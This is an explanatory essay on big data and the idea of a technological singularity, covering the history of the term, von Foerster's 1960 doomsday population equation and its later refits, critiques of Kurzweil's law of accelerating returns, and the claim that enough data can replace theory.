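# Big data and the idea of a technological singularity

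## What "big data" and "the singularity" mean

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which humans can no longer control, understand or predict machine intelligence, or technical change in general. Big data means data sets too large, fast or varied for older methods, and the practice of using automated statistics to draw conclusions from them. The two ideas developed separately. Mathematicians, novelists and inventors worked out the singularity over half a century, mostly by thinking about the speed of computers, while big data began around 2001 as a problem for company database managers. The ideas became linked because the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that now prompt talk of a singularity acquire their abilities from very large collections of text, pictures and recordings.

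### Big data

The usual definition of big data comes from a research note of February 2001, which Doug Laney reprinted in *Deja VVVu* (2012). Laney was then an analyst at Meta Group, a technology advisory firm that later became part of Gartner. He wrote that online commerce was making data harder to manage in three ways: its volume, its velocity and its variety. Volume is the quantity of data. A firm could now collect up to ten times as much data about a single sale, and firms that had come to see information as an asset were reluctant to discard any. Velocity is how fast data arrives and how soon somebody needs an answer from it. Variety is the mix of incompatible formats, structures and meanings, which Laney expected to be the worst obstacle for the next few years. He never used the phrase "big data" in the note. He also wrote that the relative value of each data point falls as volume grows,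 which is a reason not to expect too much from quantity alone.

Other writers kept adding Vs. In 2012, Laney considered these additions interesting and important, but not part of the definition. *Occam's Razor for Big Data?* (Dresp-Langley, Ekseth and colleagues, 2019), a review of the field's methods, uses five Vs, adding veracity (whether the data is accurate) and value to the original three. It still concludes that big data has no clear definition.

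Writers also disagree about what kind of thing big data is. *Big data, bigger dilemmas* (Ekbia, Mattioli and colleagues, 2015) reports that at a 2013 meeting of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, all 150 delegates had heard of big data but only about a tenth were prepared to define it. The paper found several kinds of definition in use. Some writers define big data as a product, meaning data of a certain size. Some define it by process, so that data counts as big when the usual tools can't store and analyse it. Others call data big when no single person could take it in; one computer scientist estimated that all the words a person hears in a lifetime come to less than a terabyte (a thousand gigabytes) of text. The paper adds that big data is also a social movement, in which companies, universities and government agencies promote a vision of what the technology will do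 that exceeds the reality.

Size is a poor test of whether data is "big data." One writer they cite says the term doesn't apply to the email of a company with 100,000 employees who each have several gigabytes of mail. At three gigabytes each, that mail would fill 300 terabytes. This is more than twice the size of the Sloan Digital Sky Survey's archive after its first decade (140 terabytes), and that telescope project is often used as a prime example of big data. The process definition handles such cases better, but it depends on the tools of the day, so a data set can stop being big data as tools improve.

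Headline figures also combine data that exists only briefly with data that is kept. Dresp-Langley and colleagues quote a forecast by the network company Cisco that people and machines would generate about 850 zettabytes in 2021 (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes) but store or use only 7.2 zettabytes, less than one per cent of the total.

### How a machine learns from examples

An ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote. A machine-learning system starts with a general formula containing many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and sets them using examples, called training data.

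Suppose a system estimates the price of a flat by multiplying its floor area by one adjustable number, which starts at 3,000 euros per square metre. The first example is a flat of 50 square metres that sold for 200,000 euros. The system estimates 150,000, which is too low, so the training procedure raises the number slightly and moves on to the next flat. After many thousands of flats, the number settles near the value that minimises the total error. Engineers then test the system on flats that were not in the training data, because a system can fit its examples very well and still fail on new ones.

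Deep learning, the method behind most current AI, runs the same loop on a neural network, a formula with many layers and often billions of parameters, each layer reworking the output of the layer below. For a system that writes text, the example is a passage with the next word hidden, the guess is a word, and the right answer is the word that the author wrote. Nobody has to label anything, so almost any text can serve as training data. (Dresp-Langley and colleagues call deep learning "unsupervised" by nature, meaning that no expert tells the network which features to look for. The term more often means training without labelled answers, and plenty of deep learning does use labelled answers.)

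Machine translation illustrates the change of method. Researchers had tried for decades to write down the rules people use to express things. Franz Och, who worked on translation at Google, told Xconomy's *Inside Google's Age of Augmented Humanity* (2011) that for his team translation was "a computer science problem, not a linguistics problem". The pioneers of the statistical approach in the 1990s had come from speech recognition, where it was already clear that feeding a system many recordings of speech was easier than codifying the rules of speech.

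### Singularities in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, often because its value grows towards infinity. For example, 1 divided by *x* is 10 at *x* = 0.1 and 1,000 at *x* = 0.001, but it is undefined at *x* = 0. If *x* stands for the years left until some date, the formula describes a quantity that reaches infinity on that date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. In this kind of growth, called hyperbolic, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so it can produce enormous numbers but does not reach infinity on any date.

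Mathematicians also study essential singularities. In any neighbourhood of such a point, however small, the function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value instead of heading steadily for infinity. Knowing that you are near the point therefore tells you almost nothing about what the function will do.

In physics, singularities appear in general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. At the centre of a black hole, the equations give an infinite curvature of space and time, which most physicists take as a sign that the theory fails there and needs a successor. Around the centre lies the event horizon, a boundary that light cannot escape from within, so an outside observer can never see past it. Writers on technology have borrowed two ideas from black holes, a runaway to infinity (from the centre) and the impossibility of seeing ahead (from the horizon), and they do not always notice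 that these are different.

### How technology acquired the word

The mathematical term "singularity" was first applied to technological change in an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Both men were mathematicians, but it is unclear whether "essential" carried its technical meaning. The sentence is Ulam's summary of the conversation. Von Neumann never wrote about the idea himself, as Adam Becker points out in his chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025).

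In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task would also outdo them at designing machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought such a machine would more likely than not exist by the end of the century.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) combined Good's idea of an intelligence explosion with von Neumann's term "singularity". Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction novelist, described the singularity as a point "where our models must be discarded" and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

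The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the term with his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its opening chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), describes a future period of technical change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil derives this prediction from a "law of accelerating returns", his claim that technology improves exponentially, and he expects the singularity by 2045. He also wrongly presents the sentence from the obituary as von Neumann's own words.

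### Four senses of one word

After these borrowings "the singularity" can mean any of four things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for another.

- A growth curve that reaches infinity. Some measurable quantity, such as population or economic output, follows a hyperbolic formula with a finite-time singularity. Everything here depends on the shape of the curve.
- Machines improving machines. AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. The name for this loop is recursive self-improvement, and Good's intelligence explosion is what happens if it runs away.
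- A limit to human understanding and control. Superintelligence, meaning a machine intelligence far beyond the best humans in nearly every field, would act in ways that people could neither foresee nor restrain. No curve need go to infinity for this to happen.
- A gradual change already under way. The singularity is a stretch of years with blurred edges, and people may be living in it. In slides for a 2005 lecture, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge called this a "soft takeoff", in which even the beginning and the end may be matters of debate, and he listed Kurzweil's book as an example.

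A parable that Kurzweil tells for another purpose shows how much the senses can differ. A lake owner watches for lily pads, which double every few days. While they cover less than one per cent of the water, he decides it is safe to go on holiday. He comes back a few weeks later to find the whole lake covered and his fish dead, because seven doublings have multiplied the pads by 128.

Whether the lake went through a singularity depends on what the word means. If it means a curve that reaches infinity, the lake did not, because 128 is a modest number and the growth stopped at the shore. It also did not if the word means things designing better versions of themselves, which lily pads don't do. If it means a limit to understanding and control, the lake did go through one, at least for its owner, who lost control of it and did not see that coming. A neighbour who had counted the pads could have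 told him the date. If the word means a gradual change, that change had been under way for months before the owner packed.

Kurzweil himself switches between these senses within a single page. He writes that "we are now in the early stages of this transition", which is a claim about gradual change. He then concedes that from a strictly mathematical perspective the growth rates "will still be finite", so he is not claiming that growth becomes infinite. He adds that the changes will still appear to rupture history to people without technological enhancement. A reader who asks whether Kurzweil was right first has to specify which of these claims they mean.

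### When data entered the story

Data plays little part in the classic arguments for a singularity. Good's intelligence explosion depends only on the ability to design better machines. He estimated that a full set of artificial neurons for a brain would cost about a hundred billion dollars, and he proposed adding a store of information for only some millions more. He also estimated that a person cannot learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and a machine of the 1960s could already hold that many. The difficulty was finding the right statement quickly, and for that he wanted millions of units working in parallel.

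Good recognized that his machine would have to learn. He expected it to contain a large artificial neural network, which an instructor would teach much as one teaches a child, by positive and negative reinforcement. He also sketched a statistical dictionary, whose maker would go through texts and count how often each word stood for each object. But the maker would have to understand the texts first, and Good discussed at length the problem of estimating probabilities for events that have never occurred. He treated training data as schooling, and did not include in his case for the intelligence explosion the idea that the amount of data might set the pace of progress.

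Vinge's argument relied almost entirely on hardware. He named four routes to superhuman intelligence, said that three of them depended largely on better computer hardware, and based his dates largely on its steady improvement. Most of the experts at a 1992 workshop he cited expected machines to have the raw power of a brain in ten to forty years, while a minority suspected that the computers of the day fell short by as much as ten orders of magnitude, a factor of ten billion. He mentioned data in passing, as when he listed "archive size" among the things growing on the internet.

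Kurzweil often uses the word "information." His opening chapter describes the yearly doubling of computer power, the doubling of internet nodes and increasingly fast genome sequencing. In a short question-and-answer text on *The Singularity Is Near*, he cites as causes the acceleration of "information-based technologies" and machines' ability to share their knowledge instantly. In these passages, he treats information as something that machines process and pass on ever faster, rather than as a stock of human examples that a machine needs before it can do anything. However, Becker describes Kurzweil's personal hope of having an AI recreate his dead father from fifty boxes of letters, music and bills, along with DNA and other people's memories.

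Data entered the discussion of the singularity from other fields. Engineers in speech recognition and translation were relying on it in the 1990s, when Vinge was tracking processor speeds. Laney's 2001 note was about warehouses of sales records, not machine intelligence. Ekbia and colleagues found that academic and press use of the phrase "big data" climbed between 2008 and 2013, and by the end of that decade scholars were discussing it alongside the singularity.

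### The two terms together

Sometimes the singularity is little more than a way to introduce a discussion of big data. One example is the chapter on "Mass Analytics" in *Evidence-Based Decision-Making* (Banasiewicz, 2019), a textbook on using data in business decisions. What appears to be the chapter's abstract starts with the hypothesis that self-improving computers will far surpass human intelligence. It then moves to an "explosion" in the variety of data and to the industry that sells storage, reporting software and advice, without explaining how these developments relate to self-improving computers.

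Dresp-Langley and colleagues connect big data to the singularity, which they call "an unavoidable issue when we discuss big data and deep learning". Their reasoning can be pieced together from the rest of their review. People build AI to cope with more data than any human can survey, and without that much data, they say, there would be no need for highly developed AI. The AI that copes best is a black box, whose results people can use without knowing how it reached them. People who hand decisions to such a system have begun to give up understanding and control, which is the singularity in one of its four senses. The argument doesn't involve an infinite curve or a self-improving machine.

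The review calls the issue unavoidable, then asks in the same passage why anyone should discuss it. It states that current technology cannot create intelligence beyond human capabilities and that AI can answer only questions that already have answers. This described the systems of 2019, and later systems have made it out of date. The review adds that experts in Japan do not regard the singularity as a problem, that it is the media and non-specialists who worry about it, and that the people in science keenest to discuss it are mostly Westerners, whose religious background may make creating artificial life seem sinful. Its closing pages suggest that big data may lead, through fully autonomous AI, to human extinction, but a few sentences later they describe the fear of a science that runs without human questions as "a collective fantasy".

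## The singularity as a growth curve that reaches infinity

Defining the singularity as the point where a growth curve reaches infinity gives it a predicted date, the best known being Friday, 13 November 2026. Such predictions are easier to test than claims about understanding or control, because anyone can check whether the event has happened by that date.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

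Call the size of a population N, and suppose that it grows at a fixed rate, a, however large it is. In symbols,

dN/dt = aN

where dN/dt is the speed at which N is growing. The solution is N = N₀e^(at), where N₀ is the starting size and e is about 2.718. The population doubles every 0.69/a years (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2), and this doubling time never changes. At a rate of 10 per cent a year, one doubling takes about seven years. After a century a single unit has become 22,000, and after a thousand years the number has 44 digits but is still finite.

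Now suppose that the growth rate rises with the population. If the rate is a multiplied by N^(1/k), where k is some positive number, the equation becomes

dN/dt = aN^(1+1/k)

To solve it, divide both sides by N^(1+1/k) and integrate:

N^(−1/k) = N₀^(−1/k) − (a/k)t

The left side shrinks as N grows; when k is 1, it is simply 1/N. The right side falls by the same amount every year, so it must reach zero, and it does so when t equals (k/a)N₀^(−1/k). But N^(−1/k) can only be zero if N is infinite. If t₀ stands for that date and K for a constant, the solution is

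N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

This is hyperbolic growth, and t₀ is its finite-time singularity.

Let k be 1, start with a single unit, and set the initial growth rate at 10 per cent, as before. The formula becomes 10/(10 − t), which gives 2 after five years, 4 after seven and a half, 8 after eight and three-quarters, and infinity after ten. The exponential reaches only 2.7 in ten years. Infinitely many doublings fit into ten years because each takes half as long as the one before, and 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on adds up to 10.

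A growing quantity reaches infinity at a finite date only if its doubling times shrink so fast that their sum is finite. If the first doubling took a year, the next half a year, the next a third of a year, the next a quarter, and so on, the total time would still grow without limit. The quantity would eventually outgrow every exponential but remain finite on every date.

On an ordinary graph, exponential and hyperbolic growth both end up looking nearly vertical. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the physicist Victor Yakovenko tells them apart by plotting 1/N instead of N. A hyperbola with k equal to 1 then becomes a straight line heading for zero, and the singularity is the point where that line would cross the axis. An exponential becomes a curve that flattens out and never touches the axis.

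The infinity also depends on treating time and population as continuous. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) points out that a version of the same model that moves forward in steps has no singularity. If next year's population is this year's plus some multiple of the square of this year's, each year's figure is finite because the previous one was. Real populations also change one birth at a time. The stepwise model still grows explosively, so it is no more realistic as a forecast.

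### The doomsday equation

The date in November 2026 comes from *Doomsday* (Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), a paper in *Science*. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves.

People who study animal populations usually assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply quickly, then compete for food, and their numbers level off along an S-shaped logistic curve. Von Foerster and his co-authors suggested that the reverse might hold for creatures that can communicate, because they can form coalitions until the whole species is in effect a single player in a game against nature. More members make the coalition more capable, which improves living conditions and speeds up growth. In their model, the growth rate rises with N, which gives the hyperbolic equation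 above.

To test the idea they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and threw out any that seemed to copy another. They then chose the values of t₀, K and k that minimised the squared errors. The result was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

with a typical error of about 7 per cent over two thousand years. The margin on the date was 5.5 years either way, so naming a day was a joke. The fraction 0.87 does fall in the middle of November, and the 13th was von Foerster's birthday.

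The formula also gives the doubling time. With T years left, the population is K/T^k. It will be twice as large when T × 2^(−1/k) years are left, so the doubling takes T × (1 − 2^(−1/k)) years. With k at 0.99, the expression in brackets is about 0.50, so the population always doubles in about half the time remaining. In 1960, with 67 years left, the formula predicted that the next three doublings would take 34, 17 and 8 years. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) gives the actual population as 3 billion in 1960 and 6 billion in 1999. That doubling took 39 years rather than 34, which is a respectable result for a formula fitted to so little data.

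The table compares the formula with the real population, in billions.

| Year | Years left | Formula | Real population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 66.9 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 52.9 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 39.9 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 26.9 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 6.9 | 27 | 7.8 |
| 2023 | 3.9 | 47 | 8.1 |

Von Foerster and colleagues also ran the formula with less data and further back in time. Charlemagne, using the evidence of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The time remaining was also shrinking, so the error fell much less as a share of it. The formula's close fit to two thousand years of data doesn't make it reliable outside them. Extended further back, it puts the first human, a lone "Adam", about 200 billion years ago, though astronomers of the time thought the universe was at most 24 billion years old.

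Readers have argued ever since about how serious the paper was. Its most quoted line is that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve: "They will be squeezed to death." The historian Alan MacEachern, who went through von Foerster's archive for *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026), found that in the original version of the line they choked. Von Foerster had trained as a magician, and he defended the article in print without breaking character. He once wrote a withering reply to a letter that itself turned out to be a joke. Luis Rocha, who knew him, writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that von Foerster wanted to show that forecasting such a system from a fixed model is hopeless, and to push people to act on population growth.

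The paper's text supports that reading. It ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population, which would reduce the average family to just over two children. Its subtitle also makes the forecast conditional on population continuing to grow as it had for two millennia. That condition failed, so the missed date doesn't refute the paper, though it does count against treating such a curve as a law.

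### What happened to the curve

The formula went wrong earlier than the table shows. It gives a yearly growth rate of 0.99 divided by the years remaining, which works out to 1.5 per cent in 1960 and 2.1 per cent in about 1980. By Johansen and Sornette's figures, the real rate peaked at 2.1 per cent around 1970 and then fell. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who puts the peak in the early 1960s. For some years, then, the population grew faster than the formula predicted and ended up several hundred million above its prediction.

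The real population stayed ahead of the formula's predictions until the mid-1990s. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, puts it still ahead at the halfway point in 1994, while IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) puts it behind from about 1993. Both accounts describe the same slow crossing. The formula still gave good totals for two decades after growth stopped accelerating, and MacEachern says that it did better than most demographers in the 1970s and 1980s. A good match with the total was therefore weak evidence that growth was still accelerating.

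UA.News calls the model exponential, a common mistake that changes the forecast. Exponential growth at the peak rate of 2.1 per cent, starting from 3 billion in 1960, gives about 12 billion people in 2026. That is also far too high, but exponential growth never reaches infinity, so there is no doomsday date.

The demographer Dalkhat Ediev explained the slowdown in population growth to the Austrian press, in remarks carried by Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* shortly before the date. Growth had accelerated mainly because fewer children were dying, and that effect runs out once child mortality is low. Meanwhile, people almost everywhere came to want about two children, which limits growth without any deliberate control. Biology would have stopped the curve anyway. Eighteen months before the date, the formula predicts that the population will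 double in nine months, the length of a pregnancy. For that to happen, every female on Earth, including infants and grandmothers, would have to bear twins, and nobody could die.

Ediev thinks the formula may have captured a real feedback, in which larger populations produce more knowledge, knowledge improves survival, and better survival produces larger populations. In his view, this feedback operated for some centuries but could not last.

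The economist Javier Birchenall made a similar point in *Science* in the autumn of 2026. According to Tiroler Tageszeitung, he argued that von Foerster's mathematics was sound and that his mistake was to treat a passing phase of history as a universal law. As a parody, Birchenall projected that the planet would be empty on 5 May 3108 if Japan's present rate of natural decrease, 0.77 per cent, were a universal trend. He gave the same warning about forecasts for artificial intelligence, where present rates of progress may be real and important but not lead to endlessly accelerating growth.

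His warning is fair, but it leaves open when a given trend will break. The population formula worked well as a forecast for about thirty years, which is long enough to matter. On the day itself, researchers at a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna discussed superintelligent computers among other threats, and Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) reports that they also debated whether warnings of catastrophe help to prevent it. A forecast can fail because people act on it, although von Foerster's paper is hardly the reason families became smaller around the world.

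### Later fits, and what they make of the date

Yakovenko repeated the exercise with figures from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found hyperbolic growth only between 1700 and 2000. Until about 3000 BCE, growth was roughly exponential, and so slow that the population took nearly three thousand years to triple. Growth then sped up gradually until around 1700, when it switched to a much steeper path, a change Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. From then until 2000, 1/N falls in a nearly straight line that would reach zero in 2030, but after 2000 the points bend away from the line. Von Foerster and colleagues had fitted a single curve to what now look like separate periods.

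Yakovenko predicts that instead of reaching a singularity, the world's population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and fall to 5.82 billion by 2062. This part of the paper is much weaker. He borrowed the formula for the peak from quantum physics, where it describes two lines that approach each other and then veer apart. The formula is symmetrical near the peak, so the predicted decline mirrors the earlier rise and isn't based on any evidence about births and deaths. The peak also looks too low. His data stop at 8.06 billion in 2023, when the world was still adding around 70 million people a year. At that pace, the population would pass his maximum by 2026.

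In 2001, Johansen and Sornette put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years. They got the same date from population and economic data, which they took as a sign that the two accelerate together. But their own trials show that the data fix the date only loosely. When they set it in advance at 2030, 2040 or 2050, all three gave passable fits to the population figures. When they used a simple formula to estimate the date from the data, they got 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow Jones index of American shares and 2067 for a rival index. They got 2052 only with a more elaborate formula, which adds waves that get shorter as the date approaches. As they explain, many combinations of date and exponent fit almost equally well, so the ten-year margin covers the uncertainty within one model but not the uncertainty about which model to use.

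They took a singularity in a formula as a sign that the system is about to change its behaviour, not that anything would become infinite. They thought it quite possible that humanity had already entered the transition, since population growth had peaked some thirty years earlier. Bellina and colleagues object even to this interpretation, because the equations do not include food supply, contraception or any other limit, and so the singular date cannot show when a limit will take effect. They also mention a fit to output per person that gave a singularity in 2005. Some took this as a nearly correct prediction of the 2008 financial crisis, but Bellina and colleagues consider it a coincidence.

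Economic growth has also stopped following the curve. For most of recorded history, the world economy took less and less time to double, but around 1960 the doubling time stopped shrinking. One explanation uses Ediev's feedback, in which inventions allowed more people to live and more people made more inventions, so each round went faster. When richer families began to choose fewer children, extra wealth no longer led to extra inventors, and the feedback broke. Machines that invent could in principle restore it. That would be a singularity in the second sense, but the old population data are not evidence for it, because they describe feedback that depended on births.

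### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil's argument also starts from a curve, but he uses different mathematics and explains it less clearly. He bases his law of accelerating returns on the idea that each generation of tools helps people build the next. His evidence is partly data from computing and partly a chart of great events, ranging from the formation of the galaxy to the internet. The chart plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one, and the intervals get steadily shorter.

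In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh points out that exponential growth has no mathematical singularity. A date therefore cannot be derived from the law alone. Kurzweil sometimes adds that the rate of exponential growth is itself growing exponentially, but this doesn't help, because the doubling times still don't shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total.

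Kurzweil got his date of 2045 by estimating when the machine intelligence created in a year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. He called that point the singularity. Setting a threshold is a sound way to get a date from an exponential, and the date is not very sensitive to the level chosen. If capacity doubles every year, a threshold a thousand times higher is reached only about ten years later. But the curve has no special feature at the threshold, so the claim that 2045 is singular needs a separate, supported argument about what such machines would do.

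Walsh also objects that the shape of the growth curve depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Suppose computing power doubles every year and each doubling adds ten points to a machine's score on some test. Computing power then grows exponentially while the score rises in a straight line, and somebody has to decide which of them measures intelligence. Any exponential curve also becomes a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale. Population does not have this problem, because everybody agrees on how to count people.

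The chart of great events has the opposite trouble. Kurzweil called the pattern exponential, but Andrey Korotayev found in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018) that it is hyperbolic. Korotayev took the list of events behind one of Kurzweil's charts, which the physicist Theodore Modis had compiled, and turned each interval into a rate by dividing one by its length. An interval of a hundred years, for example, becomes a rate of 0.01 events a year. The rates follow a simple formula,

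rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)

which accounts for 99.9 per cent of the variation on a logarithmic scale. This curve does have a singularity, in 2029. A few pages after the chart, Kurzweil illustrates what mathematicians mean by a singularity with a curve of the same kind, and he doesn't seem to have noticed the resemblance. Korotayev doesn't expect an explosion in 2029 either. He thinks the date more likely marks the point after which change begins to slow.

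Most of the fit may come from how people compile such lists. Under Korotayev's formula, each milestone falls about halfway between the previous one and 2029. The interval after a milestone can never be longer than the time left before 2029, so no rate can be less than about half what the formula gives. A rate could be far above the formula only if the list had several separate milestones close together in the distant past, and compilers tend to merge those. In the 27-entry Modis list, which Bellina and colleagues reprint, a single entry two billion years ago covers complex cells, sexual reproduction, photosynthesis, oxygen in the atmosphere and plate tectonics, while modern physics and the discovery of DNA's structure get separate entries fifty years apart. People know the recent past in more detail and care about it more, so even a compiler trying to be fair would tend to include more milestones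 from recent times.

Kurzweil anticipated the charge of hand-picking. He plotted fifteen lists from different sources, including an encyclopaedia and a natural history museum, and found the same trend in them. Korotayev adds that another physicist, Alexander Panov, compiled a list in Moscow without knowing of Modis's work in Geneva, and that it gives a singularity in 2027. These replies show that no single author rigged the result, but they don't remove a bias that all the authors share, since they were all looking back from about the year 2000. The close agreement on the date is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the most recent few entries determine the date. Modis puts the Cambrian explosion, the sudden diversification of animal life, at 430 million years ago, and Panov puts it between 590 and 510 million, but such differences hardly move the date. Modis later argued that the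 singularity cannot happen.

The formula can also be tested on the years since. It predicts four or five new milestones on the scale of the Renaissance or the Industrial Revolution between 2000 and 2026, and by the end of 2026 they should be arriving more often than every eighteen months. A believer could propose candidates from recent progress in AI, but a sceptic could count them all as a single event. The lack of a rule for deciding what counts as a separate milestone is a serious defect in the data set.

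Independently compiled records of invention show less extreme growth. The number of US patents grew very fast until about 1860 and has grown exponentially since, according to Bellina and colleagues. The number of distinct technology codes that examiners use to classify patents grew only linearly, at least until 1980. Bellina and colleagues treat each patent as a combination of codes, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of codes. Inventors can thus keep recombining old ideas at an accelerating pace without any singularity.

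The philosopher Alfred Nordmann rejected the premise that technology is accelerating. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008) he compared his own life with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power, and child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80 per cent in her lifetime. Nordmann, born in 1956, could point mainly to computers and the birth-control pill. His comparison is a useful corrective to charts that treat processor speed as the measure of all technological progress, but his examples are as hand-picked as Kurzweil's milestones, and the paper predates nearly all of the AI now under debate.

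Nordmann's objection to extrapolation is stronger. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, held for so long partly because the industry adopted it as a plan and spent heavily to meet it. The many other fields to which enthusiasts applied the curve had no such plan. His example is the brain-computer interface. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute to a computer using brain signals, and by 2006 they could send 40. Enthusiasts projected that the method would be as fast as speech by 2020. Continuing the curve gives 1.4 million bits a minute in that year. Nordmann joked that the computer would soon be transmitting thoughts before people had them. He wrote that the real limit was the intense concentration each bit required, which would not show up in a graph of past speeds.

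Kurzweil responds to objections about limits by arguing that they apply to one technology at a time. Each technology follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then flat. As it flattens, people have more reason to develop a successor, which continues the overall trend, as transistors did after vacuum tubes. He repeated the general argument, and the date of 2045, in a sequel published in 2024. Brain interfaces support him up to a point. Researchers got round Nordmann's limit with implants that decode a person's attempts to speak, and in 2023 these reached 60 to 80 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. This successor was later and slower than the earlier curve had implied. Population is a counterexample. Falling child mortality had raised the growth rate, but when that effect ran out, nothing replaced it and the rate declined. Whether a successor is available depends on the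 field and can't be inferred from how smooth the earlier curve was.

Pedersen's *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026) half-jokingly tries to fit hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress. Only the yearly count of papers about "emergent" behaviour curved towards infinity at a particular date, in 2034. Straight lines fit the other four measures better, including test scores and the amount of text a dollar buys.

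### The growth of digital data

Some early discussions of an information explosion also treated the volume of digital data as heading for a singularity. Makarenko (2011), in *Phenomenological Model for Growth of Volumes Digital Data*, set out to test this idea. He combined industry reports with a survey by Martin Hilbert and Priscila López of the world's capacity to store, communicate and compute information. In his series, the amount of data produced each year rises from 186 exabytes in 2006 to 2,502 in 2012. (A thousand exabytes make a zettabyte.) The 2012 figure must have been a forecast, since the paper is from 2011.

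Makarenko fitted two curves to the seven figures. An exponential with a doubling time of 1.7 years gave a correlation of 0.9997. A logistic, the S-curve of the fruit flies, did slightly better, at 0.9999. On the logistic curve, yearly production reaches half its ceiling in 2015 and 90 per cent by 2020, then levels off at 13.2 zettabytes.

With seven data points, that difference can't show which curve is right, particularly as the logistic has one more adjustable number. He also ran both curves backwards to estimate when the world first produced one bit of digital data in a year. The exponential gave 1885 and the logistic 1898. He used the average date of early inventions such as the telegraph, 1883, for comparison, so the exponential came closer on this rough test. He still rejected it because it would have people producing more bits a year than the universe has elementary particles by 2342.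 This is a sound argument that exponential growth must end at some point in the next three centuries, but it doesn't support a ceiling of 13.2 zettabytes or a slowdown in 2015. When the series ended, production was still below a fifth of the supposed ceiling, and at that stage an S-curve and an exponential look almost the same.

For 2021, the exponential curve gives about 95 zettabytes and the logistic curve about 12. Cisco's forecast for that year is far above both curves for all data generated, but below both for data that people store or use. Whether Makarenko's ceiling seems plausible therefore depends on which of the two measures is used. Neither of his curves reaches infinity at a finite date.

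## Whether enough data can replace theory

The volume of data can change what machines can discover even if its growth never reaches infinity. Around 2008, some technology writers began to argue that this had already happened. If computers can find reliable patterns that no person could have found and nobody can explain, that would be an early form of the singularity, in the sense of a limit to human understanding.

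### The claim and its premises

*The End of Theory* (Anderson, 2008) makes the boldest case that enough data can replace theory. Chris Anderson, then editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, wrote that scientists had always proposed a model and tested it. They distrusted correlations alone because two things can rise and fall together by coincidence. Anderson thought that petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) made this caution unnecessary. "Correlation is enough," he wrote, and computers could search for patterns without a hypothesis about what they would find.

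Chris Anderson's essay "The End of Theory" used Google as its model. Google's search engine ranked a page by the statistics of the links leading to it, without analysing what the page meant. The essay also claimed that, given enough text, Google could translate Klingon, a language invented for *Star Trek*, into Farsi as easily as French into German. That much Klingon text does not exist, and the method depends heavily on what people happen to have written. The essay's main scientific example was the geneticist Craig Venter, who sequenced DNA from seawater and later from air and discovered thousands of unknown species. Venter could say almost nothing about how they looked or lived, because all he had was stretches of DNA that matched nothing in the database.

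Drawing on their experience at Google, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009) argued more narrowly in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* that simple models with a lot of data repeatedly beat elaborate models with less. The speech and translation programs of the time relied largely on counting. If "a strong cup of" occurred 1,000 times in a large body of text and "coffee" came next 600 times, a program would give "coffee" a probability of 0.6. In 2006 Google released such counts for a trillion words of web text. The text was full of misspellings and broken sentences, whereas an older research collection of a million words was carefully annotated, but the web text was a million times larger, which outweighed its faults.

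More data also improved photo editing. One program removed an unwanted car or person from a photograph and filled the hole with a piece of another photograph. It worked badly with thousands of photographs to choose from and well with millions. Halevy and his co-authors concluded that for many tasks, about a billion examples cover nearly every distinction people care about, so the program can do without general rules. Writing the rules by hand was also expensive. One project spent $10,000 a page to encode a chemistry textbook.

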